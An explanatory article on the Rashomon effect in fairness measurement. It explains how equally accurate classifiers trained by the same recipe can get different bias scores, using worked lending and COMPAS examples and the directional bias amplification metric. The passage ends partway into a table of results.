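# The Rashomon effect in fairness measurement: why equally accurate models get different bias scores, and what averaging over label assignments and confidence intervals can do about it

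## Bias scores, accuracy and repeated training

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well on the same task. It matters for fairness because models that make nearly the same number of mistakes can distribute those mistakes very differently between men and women, or among ethnic groups. Someone who measures the bias of a single trained model may therefore learn very little about the training method, which would produce a different model if it were run again.

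Most of these models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A bank might use one to predict from credit histories which applicants will repay a loan. Developers fit the classifier to past cases with known outcomes (the training data), then check it on other past cases they held back (the test set). Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the prediction matches the outcome.

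Accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of whom it affects. To measure fairness, researchers split the test set into protected groups, meaning people who share a gender, race, religion or other attribute that should not determine their outcomes. They compute a rate for each group, such as the error rate or the rate of positive predictions, and take the difference, which is called the group gap. A bias score is the value of a fairness metric for one trained model on one test set. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) included more than 71 such metrics in one software toolkit, arguing that no single metric is best in every context. Four simple ones are common.

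### Four group metrics

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 past borrowers, 500 men and 500 women. A positive prediction means "will repay", and the borrower gets a loan. Comparing one model's predictions with the actual outcomes gives a confusion table for each group.

| Men (500) | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid (300) | 270 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) |
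| Defaulted (200) | 50 false positives (FP) | 150 true negatives (TN) |

| Women (500) | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid (200) | 140 true positives (TP) | 60 false negatives (FN) |
| Defaulted (300) | 60 false positives (FP) | 240 true negatives (TN) |

The model is right about 420 men and 380 women, so its accuracy is 80%. Three rates follow from each table.

| Rate | Formula | Men | Women |
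|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate (PR) | (TP + FP) / group size | 320/500 = 64% | 200/500 = 40% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 270/300 = 90% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 50/200 = 25% | 60/300 = 20% |

The four metrics compare these rates across the groups:

- Demographic parity gap = |PR(men) − PR(women)| = 24 points
- True positive rate gap, or equal opportunity gap = |TPR(men) − TPR(women)| = 20 points
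- False positive rate gap = |FPR(men) − FPR(women)| = 5 points
- Average odds = ½ × (true positive rate gap + false positive rate gap) = 12.5 points

Zero means parity on all of them. Absolute gaps like these are still the usual measure, for instance in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Two versions of average odds are in use. Bellamy and colleagues average the signed differences, so a 20-point true positive gap in favour of men and a 20-point false positive gap in favour of women would cancel to zero. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, take absolute values first, as in the list above, and would give the same model a score of 20.

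The metrics also reflect different ideas of what is unfair. Demographic parity ignores who actually repaid, so it can be used when nobody knows the true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats this as a serious flaw. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. The paper proposes equalized odds instead, which requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups, and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rate to be the same.

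In the example the two ideas collide, because 60% of the men repaid and only 40% of the women did. Write b for a group's repayment rate. Then PR = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. Suppose both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalized odds demands. Subtracting one group's PR from the other's leaves

PR(men) − PR(women) = (TPR − FPR) × (b(men) − b(women)).

This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier approves good and bad risks equally often and is useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives the same two exceptions graphically. So a single fixed model can look fair on one metric and unfair on another. Retraining adds a different problem, because the score can change even when the metric, data and method stay the same.

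### What changes from one training run to the next

A training run is one complete training of a model, with its own random choices. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from initial weights and adjusts them, one small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the model's mistakes.

Several steps in building a neural network involve chance. Researchers first divide the data into a training set and a test set, usually at random. The starting weights are random, because similar parts of the network would learn the same thing if they started with identical weights. The software randomly reshuffles the examples before each pass through them. Many networks also use dropout, which blanks out a random part of the signal at each step to guard against memorising the training data.

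A new data split changes both the model and the test set, so a bias score can change for two reasons. Ganesh and colleagues used the same split for all their models, which leaves only training variance, the variation in a bias score when researchers repeat the same training recipe and score each model on the same test set.

All these random choices come from a generator that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same starting weights, data order and dropout pattern, but not always the same model. In *Reproducibility* (2018), the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used training library, warn that results may differ between software releases, between platforms, and between ordinary and graphics processors, even with identical seeds. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues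 trained an image classifier 16 times on the same hardware and software, with every seed fixed, and got accuracies from 77.3% to 80.2%. Parallel processes finish in a varying order, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round after each step, that order affects the total, and these tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

Fixing the seed makes a training run nearly repeatable, but the resulting model may still be unusual for its recipe. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined the model cards, or public description pages, of language models on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 198 cards, 110 listed a seed, and in 92 of those the seed was 42, usually because the training library sets that value by default. Anyone who reuses 42 gets one model from the range that the recipe can produce, and can't tell from that model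 alone where in the range it falls.

### Two runs, two verdicts

Suppose the bank trains its classifier again and changes only the seed. The new model approves 80% of the people who repaid (240 of 300 men and 160 of 200 women) and 20% of those who defaulted (40 of 200 men and 60 of 300 women).

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mistakes about men | 80 | 100 |
| Mistakes about women | 120 | 100 |
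| Demographic parity gap | 24 points | 12 points |
| True positive rate gap | 20 points | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | 5 points | 0 |
| Average odds | 12.5 points | 0 |

Twenty mistakes have moved from women to men, and accuracy, which adds the two groups together, has not moved at all. An auditor who saw only run 1 would report that the method turns away creditworthy women three times as often as creditworthy men (30% against 10%). An auditor who saw only run 2 would report perfect equality of opportunity. Each would be right about the model and wrong to pin the result on the method. (The 12 points of demographic parity gap in run 2 are the product from the formula above, 0.6 × 0.2.)

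Real runs are less tidy but show the same pattern. When Ganesh and colleagues retrained the same network many times, average odds varied widely from run to run, while the F1 score, a measure of overall predictive performance, stayed within a much narrower range. Runs can also get opposite verdicts. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues reproduced a published method for reducing gender bias and scored it on disparate impact, which compares the groups' positive prediction rates as a ratio. On their scale, 0% is perfectly fair, and a limit of 20%, which has figured in a US legal case, separates fair from unfair. One run scored 17.9% and passed, while another with the same data, settings and seed scored 20.4% and failed. The scores are only 2.5 points apart, so the example is better evidence that a pass mark is fragile than that bias varies widely. Still, a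 developer who had trained the model only once would not have known that another run could reverse the verdict.

### Why papers report one model

Most developers train a model only once, or at least report only one run. Pham and colleagues looked at 225 papers that trained and tested neural networks, all from leading conferences in software engineering, AI and computer systems, and found that about 19.5% used repeated runs. Repeated runs were somewhat more common in research on the fairness of such systems, where Qian and colleagues found them in 11 of 32 papers from 2016 to 2020.

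Developers and researchers still rarely report results from more than one training run. In October 2026 Choi and colleagues found such results on three of the 198 model cards in their random sample, and on none of the 98 cards they checked among the most downloaded models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* that speech recognition researchers almost always report demographic gaps from a single run, and they include their own earlier benchmark in the criticism.

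Cost is the usual explanation for not repeating training, and for large models it is a good one. Ganesh and colleagues estimate that training one model of the quality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, costs about $450,000, which is too much to spend 50 times for an error bar. Bouthillier (2021) points out that most researchers can afford only a few model fits, so many sources of variation go unexamined. But cost can't be the full explanation, because some models are cheap enough to train many times. The main network in the study by Ganesh and colleagues has a single hidden layer of 64 units, and they trained it 50 times in each condition. Choi and colleagues did 2,124 runs of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task and costs less than training a new one.

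Some of the rest is due to unawareness. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software alone can make runs with the same seed produce different results. Some of it is also due to how the field frames its problems. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that standard learning theory gives no reason to prefer one model over another of equal complexity and equally good performance, so the standard procedure returns just one. That is sensible if people only want accuracy on similar data, but not if they also care about a property that accuracy does not determine, such as a group gap.

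### Breiman and the name

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give irreconcilable accounts of a samurai's death. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), where he attacked the practice, then dominant among statisticians, of assuming that a particular kind of equation generated the data, fitting it, and drawing conclusions about the world from the fitted equation.

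Breiman's simplest illustration is a search for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. He argued that many of these equations will generally have an error within 1% of the lowest, and he wrote out three hypothetical examples. The first and third have one variable in common, with very different coefficients, and the second shares no variable with either. A scientist who wanted to know which variables matter would get three different answers, with errors too similar to justify choosing one.

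He had seen the same thing with other methods. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of branching questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Fairness researchers later ran larger versions of this last experiment by changing the random seed.

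According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Breiman argued that if many different models fit equally well, the statistician cannot determine which of them generated the data. He was concerned with explanation rather than gaps between groups, but his argument applies to any property on which good models can differ. Rudin and colleagues list fairness among those properties, along with the choice of important variables and the predictions for individual people. They trained seven kinds of model on a dataset of credit histories, and all had accuracies between about 70% and 74%. Scrambling one variable, the share of available revolving credit in use, raised the error measure of logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of a two-layer additive model. A lender could have chosen either model based on accuracy, but the choice could have affected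 an applicant with heavy card debt.

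## Why equal accuracy leaves the bias score open

Before asking how much a bias score can vary among equally good models, someone has to decide which models count as equally good. Researchers usually do this with the Rashomon set: all models in a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Write H for the class of models (all small decision trees, for example), L(h) for the loss of a model h, and h* for the model in H with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε, the set is

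R(H, ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}.

Loss is any measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. The simplest is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. If the best tree is wrong 10% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that is wrong at most 11% of the time.

Definitions differ in the baseline from which they measure the tolerance. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses no reference model and admits every model whose loss is at most ε. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) starts from a model already in use, such as a bank's current credit score, and admits models whose loss is within some percentage of that benchmark's. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) measures from the most accurate classifier possible with the same information.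 So "within 1%" can mean within one percentage point of accuracy, or a loss at most 1% higher than the benchmark's. If the reference model has a 10% error rate, the first reading allows error rates up to 11%, and the second only up to 10.1%.

### Three neighbouring ideas

*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of a classifier within ε of the best one that gives a different prediction for at least one person. Because one person is enough to meet this definition, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of the extent of multiplicity relative to a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if a single other model from the set replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model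 in the set disagrees with the baseline. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, because the disagreements it counts can come from different models.

With a tolerance of 1%, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% in their experiments on predicting reoffending. In a dataset on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

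These counts depend on treating predictions as yes or no. Hsu and Calmon point out that one model might give a person a 49% chance and another 51%, a small difference that a 50% cut-off turns into a disagreement. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, therefore count a conflict only when the estimated risk changes by at least a set amount. That amount can differ between fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

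Two models can disagree about many individuals and still have identical group rates if the disagreements cancel out within each group, so predictive multiplicity does not by itself change a bias score. But two models with different bias scores on the same test set must classify at least one person differently.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently in real-world use. The Rashomon set is usually larger than the set of models a procedure can return, because it includes every good model in the class, even those that no ordinary training run would reach. D'Amour and colleagues also focused mainly on how models behave under new conditions,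 whereas bias scores can already differ on the original test set.

Different metrics can give conflicting results for a single model, as in the lending example. Seeing the Rashomon effect requires comparing equally accurate models on the same metric.

### The error budget

Some simple algebra shows why accuracy can't settle the bias score. Suppose group A makes up a share p of the test set and group B makes up the rest. Write e_A and e_B for their error rates. The overall error rate e is the weighted average:

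e = p·e_A + (1 − p)·e_B.

Knowing a model's accuracy means knowing e, and p is a fact about the test set. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. Solving it for e_A and subtracting the result from e_B gives

e_B − e_A = (e_B − e) / p.

So the gap depends on how many of the errors fall in group B, which accuracy doesn't measure. If none do, e_A is e/p and the gap is −e/p. If all of them do, e_B and the gap are both e/(1 − p). The gap can also take any value in between, in small steps because people are counted whole. These limits assume that e is smaller than each group's share, so that either group could contain all the errors. If group B is too small for that, the model can be wrong about everyone in it, and the upper limit becomes (1 − e)/p.

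If a model has 90% accuracy (e = 0.10) and group A makes up 80% of the test set, the gap can lie anywhere from −0.125 to 0.50. It is −0.125 when all the errors fall in group A, which makes the model wrong about one in eight people in that group, and 0.50 when they all fall in group B, which makes it wrong about half of that group. The table shows both extremes and two cases in between, for 1,000 people and 100 errors.

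| Errors in A (800 people) | Errors in B (200 people) | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% | −12.5 points |
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.5% | 20% | 12.5 points |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The model in the third row makes 20 fewer errors in group A than the model in the second row, and 20 more in group B. The two models must therefore disagree about at least 40 people, or 4% of the test set. Disagreement on that 4% is enough to turn perfect parity into an error rate for group B that is more than two and a half times group A's.

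Most of the change comes from the smaller group. The 20 errors are 2% of all the people tested. Dividing by each group's share of the test set gives a fall of 2.5 points in group A's error rate (0.02/0.8) and a rise of 10 points in group B's (0.02/0.2). In general, errors equal to a share m of the test set add m/(1 − p) to group B's error rate, so accuracy constrains a group's error rate less when the group is smaller. If a minority makes up 5% of the data, mistakes about 1% of all the people tested could raise its error rate by 20 points.

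Equal error rates would not determine the bias score either, because it also depends on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. A group's positive prediction rate equals its true rate of positive outcomes, plus its false positives and minus its false negatives as shares of the group. If the model with 10% errors in both groups makes only false positives in A and only false negatives in B, A's positive prediction rate is 10 points above its true rate and B's is 10 points below its own. Reversing the mistakes moves the demographic parity gap by 40 points without changing accuracy or either group's error rate.

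This shows only which gaps are possible. Most ways of distributing 100 errors are nowhere near the extremes. If the errors fell on people at random, group B would get between 13 and 27 of them about 95% of the time, and the gap would be less than 5 points in either direction. But training does not distribute errors at random. For example, one group's outcomes may be harder to predict, or the training data may contain fewer examples of that group. Finding out how much of the possible range real models cover requires measuring them.

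### Ranges on the COMPAS data

Several attempts to measure the range use the case of COMPAS, a commercial score developed by Northpointe that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and criminal histories.

Coston and colleagues asked how large and how small the racial disparity could be among models about as good as COMPAS. They restricted the search to logistic regressions (a standard method for estimating probabilities) that used only the defendant's age and number of prior offences. A model qualified if its loss on the training half of the data was within 1% of COMPAS's. Their algorithm searched for the smallest and the largest disparity among the qualifying models. It sets a penalty for exceeding the loss limit, refits the model with some cases weighted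 more heavily, and adjusts the penalty until neither refitting nor adjusting brings an improvement. The result can be a random mixture of two models.

Disparity here is the difference in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants. Over all defendants, it corresponds to demographic parity. Among defendants who reoffended, it corresponds to the true positive rate gap, and among those who did not, to the false positive rate gap. A positive number means the average predicted risk is higher for Black defendants.

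| Defendants compared | Smallest disparity | Largest disparity | COMPAS itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The standard errors are between 0.004 and 0.016, so sampling noise can't account for the width of these ranges. Over all defendants, models with nearly the same loss differ by up to 18 points. Even the direction of the disparity varies, with some models giving white defendants the higher average risk.

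Among defendants with the same outcome, both ends of the range are positive, so every qualifying model gives Black defendants the higher average risk. Choosing a different model changes only the size of the difference. The error-budget algebra alone would have allowed either sign. The table also shows how much of the disagreement comes from changing the model, which varies along a row, rather than the metric, which varies between rows. A model with no disparity over all defendants would still have one of at least 0.049 among those who reoffended, and switching to another model in the set would not remove it.

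COMPAS's own disparities are larger than the largest in each row. Coston and colleagues take this as a failed audit, since other models would have done as well with less disparity. It also shows how much the range owes to the chosen class. COMPAS obviously has a loss within 1% of its own, so in any class that included COMPAS, the first range would extend to at least 0.194. (COMPAS can use up to 137 features, most of which are not in the public data.)

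Missing outcomes are a further problem. The ProPublica data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and Coston and colleagues did not correct for that. They did study a similar gap in 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which could observe defaults only among the 44.9% it funded. They simulated funding decisions and defaults so that they knew the outcome for every applicant, then compared predicted risk for applicants from disadvantaged regions and other regions. Scoring the models on funded applicants alone understated the disparity for every method. A range computed only from people whom a past system approved may therefore understate the disparity too.

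Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, studied a different class of model on the COMPAS data. A rule set is a short list of "if" conditions, and it predicts that a defendant who meets any of them will reoffend. Their loss is the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, and they developed algorithms that list every rule set with a loss below a chosen limit or draw a nearly uniform sample of them. In one Rashomon set, accuracy runs from 0.56 to 0.65, and demographic parity by race and by gender varies widely. Two rule sets with similar accuracy have very different racial gaps.

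That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tolerance is so loose. In this dataset, 1.232 people did not reoffend for every one who did, so a model that predicted "will not reoffend" for everybody would be right about 55% of the time. The worst rule sets in the collection are only slightly more accurate than that. A model that predicts the same thing for everybody has no demographic parity gap and no gap in true or false positive rates. A loose tolerance can therefore include models that look fair because they give nearly everyone the same prediction. The pair of rule sets with similar accuracy is better evidence than the full spread.

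Ciaperoni and colleagues computed four fairness measures by sex for another set of models, made up of 1,409 rule sets. A random tenth of the rule sets was enough to estimate the median, quartiles and maximum of each measure, but the minimum was less stable. Someone who samples models can therefore estimate the typical gap well and still misjudge how small it could be.

### Random choice and deliberate search

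Dai and colleagues removed the restriction to one class of model by treating a model as only a list of yes-or-no predictions, one for each person. For N people there are 2^N such lists, and the question is which are accurate enough.

The reference classifier uses each person's true probability of a positive outcome and predicts whichever outcome is more likely. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying. Predicting repayment is right 55% of the time and predicting default is right 45% of the time, so switching the prediction to default adds 0.10 expected errors. For an applicant with a 95% chance, the same switch adds 0.90. In general, switching the prediction for a person with probability q adds |2q − 1| expected errors. A list of predictions belongs to the Rashomon set if its switches from the reference predictions add at most εN expected errors in total.

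With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.02, a model can make 20 additional expected errors. That allows 200 switched predictions if each adds 0.10 expected errors, but only 22 if each adds 0.90. The more borderline cases there are, the more predictions can change with little loss of accuracy. This fits an observation by Rudin and colleagues that the Rashomon effect often appears where outcomes are uncertain, as in bail, healthcare and lending.

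On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 borrowers, the number of qualifying lists grows from about 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119 as the tolerance rises from 0.005 to 0.02. That is too many to examine, so Dai and colleagues compared two ways of choosing one. They drew 950 random models at each tolerance and also searched directly for the smallest gap.

The search for demographic parity switches positive predictions to negative in the group with the higher positive prediction rate and negative predictions to positive in the other group, starting with the switches that reduce accuracy least. Each switch changes a group's rate by one divided by the size of the group. The search stops when the gap is gone or the accuracy tolerance is used up. On German Credit and on Heritage Health (184,308 people), removing the gap entirely reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult (46,443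 census records), it reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points.

Choosing models at random did much worse than the search. On German Credit with a tolerance of 0.02, drawing 40 random models and keeping the fairest gave an expected gap 46% smaller than the reference model's, whereas the search had eliminated the gap at a tolerance of 0.004. On Health, random draws from the full set hardly helped. This may be partly due to the dataset's size, since random switches tend to cancel out in a group of many thousands. So the set contains very fair models, but selecting on accuracy alone is unlikely to find one.

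The search also affects some groups more than others. Women are the smaller group in German Credit, so each switched prediction moves their rate further. At the tolerance where the gap disappears, random models changed 6.2% of predictions about women and 5.1% of those about men. The model with the smallest gap changed 11.6% of predictions about women and 3.3% of those about men.

### How much depends on the tolerance and the model class

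These ranges partly reflect the researchers' choices. Hsu and Calmon note that the Rashomon set depends on the class of models and the tolerance as well as the data. In the COMPAS results, for example, a class of two-variable regressions produced a range that did not reach the disparity of COMPAS itself. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a different estimate of the best possible model also gives a slightly different set. A range is therefore hard to interpret unless its tolerance and model class are reported with it.

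But these choices affect how wide the range is more than whether it exists. The models in the error-budget table all make exactly 100 errors, so even setting ε to zero could not exclude some of them and keep others. A finite test set also cannot justify a very strict tolerance. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy and disagree on 40 of 1,000 test cases. Their error counts will differ by six or more in about 43% of such tests, purely by chance. A rule that excluded models for being half a percentage point less accurate would therefore often exclude them by chance.

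If the limit on loss stays the same, adding models to the class cannot narrow the range of disparities. The 18 points that Coston and colleagues found with two variables and a 1% tolerance are therefore, apart from estimation error, a minimum for any larger class judged against the same benchmark. This does not hold for sets defined by distance from the best model, because a larger class may contain a better best model, and some of the old models would then no longer qualify.

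The objection is hardest to answer for models that nobody would ever train, because a list of predictions can satisfy the accuracy limit even if no standard method would produce it. Dai and colleagues reply that using only one kind of model is a choice. A company could try several kinds, set different cut-offs for different groups, or randomise some decisions, and with those tools it could produce any list of predictions that satisfies the limit.

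That helps someone looking for a fairer model, but is less useful to someone who wants to know what the usual procedure will produce. Dai and colleagues sampled ordinary logistic regressions with varied settings, which on average used only about 40% of the allowed loss of accuracy on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Health. Random models from the full set used nearly all of it. Models trained by a standard method can therefore be quite unlike typical members of the Rashomon set, and measuring how much their bias scores vary requires repeating the same training procedure many times.

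## Bias amplification and the first call for error bars

Bias amplification is the amount by which a model's predictions follow group membership more closely than the labels in the data do. It is zero when the model reproduces the inequality in the data exactly and positive when the model exaggerates it, whereas the group gaps in the lending example are zero when the groups get equal treatment. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) proposed a new formula for bias amplification in *Directional Bias Amplification*. They urged fairness researchers to publish error bars because the scores varied so much across repeated training runs of the same networks.

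### The 2017 metric and its faults

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced bias amplification using imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled by activity and by the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but the trained model predicted a man in that role 16% of the time. For each activity, the 2017 metric measures how much the share of the majority gender in the training data grows in the predictions. The average growth over 212 activities was 5 percentage points.

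Because this metric counts only the group that a label applies to more often, equally serious mistakes can get very different scores. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, a label applies to 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in the other. A model that misses all ten in the second group scores 0.2, while one that wrongly applies the label to the remaining ten in the first group scores 0.033, even though both make ten errors and strengthen the same correlation.

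The metric also ignores how common each group is. COCO, another photograph collection, has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven photographs, so the metric treats ovens as a male object, even though 56% is well below men's share of the collection. The model linked ovens with women more strongly than the data did, and the metric recorded this as a reduction in bias.

Another flaw is that the metric mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the keyboard photographs rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. This could mean that the model predicted keyboards too often in photographs of men, or that it predicted men too often in photographs of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two errors separately and traced the rise to the model's gender predictions. It predicted men too often in photographs of keyboards, but predicted keyboards too rarely in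 photographs of men.

### The directional formula

The new metric has a separate version for each direction. The one that matters here runs from attribute to task (A→T) and measures how much a person's group influences the label that the model predicts. Hall and colleagues later used this version in their work on random label assignments. Write a for a group, t for a label such as "painting", |A| for the number of groups and |T| for the number of labels. Then

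BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [ y(a,t) × Δ(a,t) + (1 − y(a,t)) × (−Δ(a,t)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of a group and a label, and

Δ(a,t) = P(model predicts t, given group a) − P(t is true, given group a),

y(a,t) = 1 if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise.

The difference Δ is how much more often the model predicts the label for a group than the label is true of that group. The indicator y gives the direction of the correlation between group and label in the data. It is 1 when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, which is P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise. When y is 1, a rise in predictions strengthens the existing correlation, so Δ keeps its sign; when y is 0, a fall in predictions strengthens it, so the sign is reversed. Dividing by |A| × |T| gives the average over all pairs. In practice, y comes from the training data and everything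 else from the test set.

Each part of the metric fixes one of the faults. The term with the reversed sign includes the groups that a label disfavours, the comparison with P(a) × P(t) accounts for differences in group size, and conditioning on a person's actual group separates the two directions. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) describes the metric as the first to separate them in classification.

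The opposite version, from task to attribute (T→A), measures how much the label influences the model's prediction of a person's group. It applies only to models that predict a group attribute such as gender, and Wang and Russakovsky think very few applications need such predictions. They also advise comparing scores only within one direction and on one dataset.

### Two models with six errors each

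Their running example has 40 photographs of women and 40 of men. Thirty of the women and ten of the men are painting. Suppose two models, invented here for illustration, label photographs with exactly these proportions.

| | Women (40) | Men (40) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually painting | 30 | 10 | |
| Model 1 predicts painting | 34 (4 false positives) | 8 (2 misses) | 6 |
| Model 2 predicts painting | 26 (4 misses) | 12 (2 false positives) | 6 |

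Women who are painting make up 30/80 = 0.375 of the photographs. Half of the photographs show women and half show painting, so the share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if gender and painting were independent. Since 0.375 is greater than 0.25, y is 1 for women. For men the share is 10/80 = 0.125, which is less than 0.25, so y is 0.

| | Δ for women | Δ for men | BiasAmp(A→T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 34/40 − 30/40 = +0.10 | 8/40 − 10/40 = −0.05 | (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = +0.075 |
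| Model 2 | 26/40 − 30/40 = −0.10 | 12/40 − 10/40 = +0.05 | (−0.10 − 0.05)/2 = −0.075 |

Both models are 92.5% accurate, with error rates of 10% for women and 5% for men, so comparing their accuracy, overall or by group, cannot distinguish them. But Model 1 exaggerates the link between women and painting, while Model 2 weakens it.

These two scores are the extremes for six errors. Each error moves the score by 1/80, up if it strengthens the link and down if it weakens it, so six errors can produce any score from −6/80 to +6/80 in steps of 2/80. With two groups of equal size and one label, the score can therefore never be further from zero than the overall error rate, and a perfect model must score zero. Accuracy limits the size of bias amplification but does not determine its sign.

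With two groups and one label, a label positively associated with women in the data must be negatively associated with men, so the score is half the difference between the model's signed demographic parity gap and the labels' signed gap. In the painting example, the labels have a gap of 50 points (75% of women against 25% of men), while Model 1 has a gap of 65 points and Model 2 a gap of 35. Half of each model's difference from the labels gives the 7.5 points above, positive for Model 1 and negative for Model 2. The labels' gap stays the same when a model is retrained and tested on the same data, so in this simple case bias amplification varies from run to run exactly half as much as the signed demographic parity gap.

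### The data as the target

The metric treats the correlations in the data as correct, so unlike demographic parity, it never penalizes a perfectly accurate model. But removing amplification reduces bias only to the level already in the training set, as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out.

That may be acceptable when the label is a plain fact about a photograph. It is much harder to defend for COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Wang and Russakovsky computed its bias amplification by race at a range of cut-offs for "high risk" and found values close to zero at almost all of them, but the groups' false positive rates differed widely at every realistic cut-off. They were not surprised by the near-zero amplification, because the designers had calibrated COMPAS by group, so that a given score means about the same recorded reoffending rate for each race.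 But the records are of arrests, which may reflect biased policing. They add that one could call a model unfair precisely because it shows no amplification, since it passes on any bias in the data.

A model can also get a negative score when its predictions differ clearly between groups. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) trained a decision tree on COMPAS data for 5,278 Black and white defendants. The recorded reoffending rates were 55.8% for Black defendants and 41.6% for white defendants, a gap of 14.3 points before rounding. The tree predicted reoffending for 51.3% and 44.6% respectively, a gap of 6.7 points. Tokas and colleagues report a score of −0.038, which is half the difference between the two gaps and is negative because the predicted gap is smaller.

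They then trained another tree on a sample in which both groups had reoffended at the same rate, 50%. It predicted reoffending for 45.8% of Black defendants and 34.5% of white defendants, creating an 11-point gap that was absent from the labels. The directional formula still gave a bias amplification of zero, because balanced data has no correlation to set a direction and y is therefore 0 for every pair. Tokas and colleagues count "reoffends" and "does not reoffend" as separate labels, so each group's change on one cancels its change on the other. Their alternative metric detects the gap, but they still prefer the directional formula for data such as hiring records, where rejections naturally far outnumber hires.

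When there is no true answer, researchers also have to choose the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. The model's T→A score was 0.137 when measured against an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when the same outputs were measured against American employment statistics.

Averaging over many labels can also hide large effects on individual labels. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, measured T→A amplification on a balanced version of imSitu and got an average of 0.7 on a scale multiplied by 100. When they ignored the signs of the individual differences, the average was 11.9, because amplification for some activities had cancelled reductions for others. They therefore recommend absolute values, but with these a model that reduces a correlation looks the same as one that exaggerates it, and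 random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Reporting each label separately, as Wang and Russakovsky suggest, avoids both problems but requires a very long table.

### Five runs for each network

Wang and Russakovsky tested their metric by covering the people in COCO photographs, either with a noisy mask or completely. They trained VGG16, an image network, five times in each condition. The figures after the ± signs give 95% confidence intervals.

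| Photographs | 2017 metric | A→T | T→A |
|---|---|---|---|
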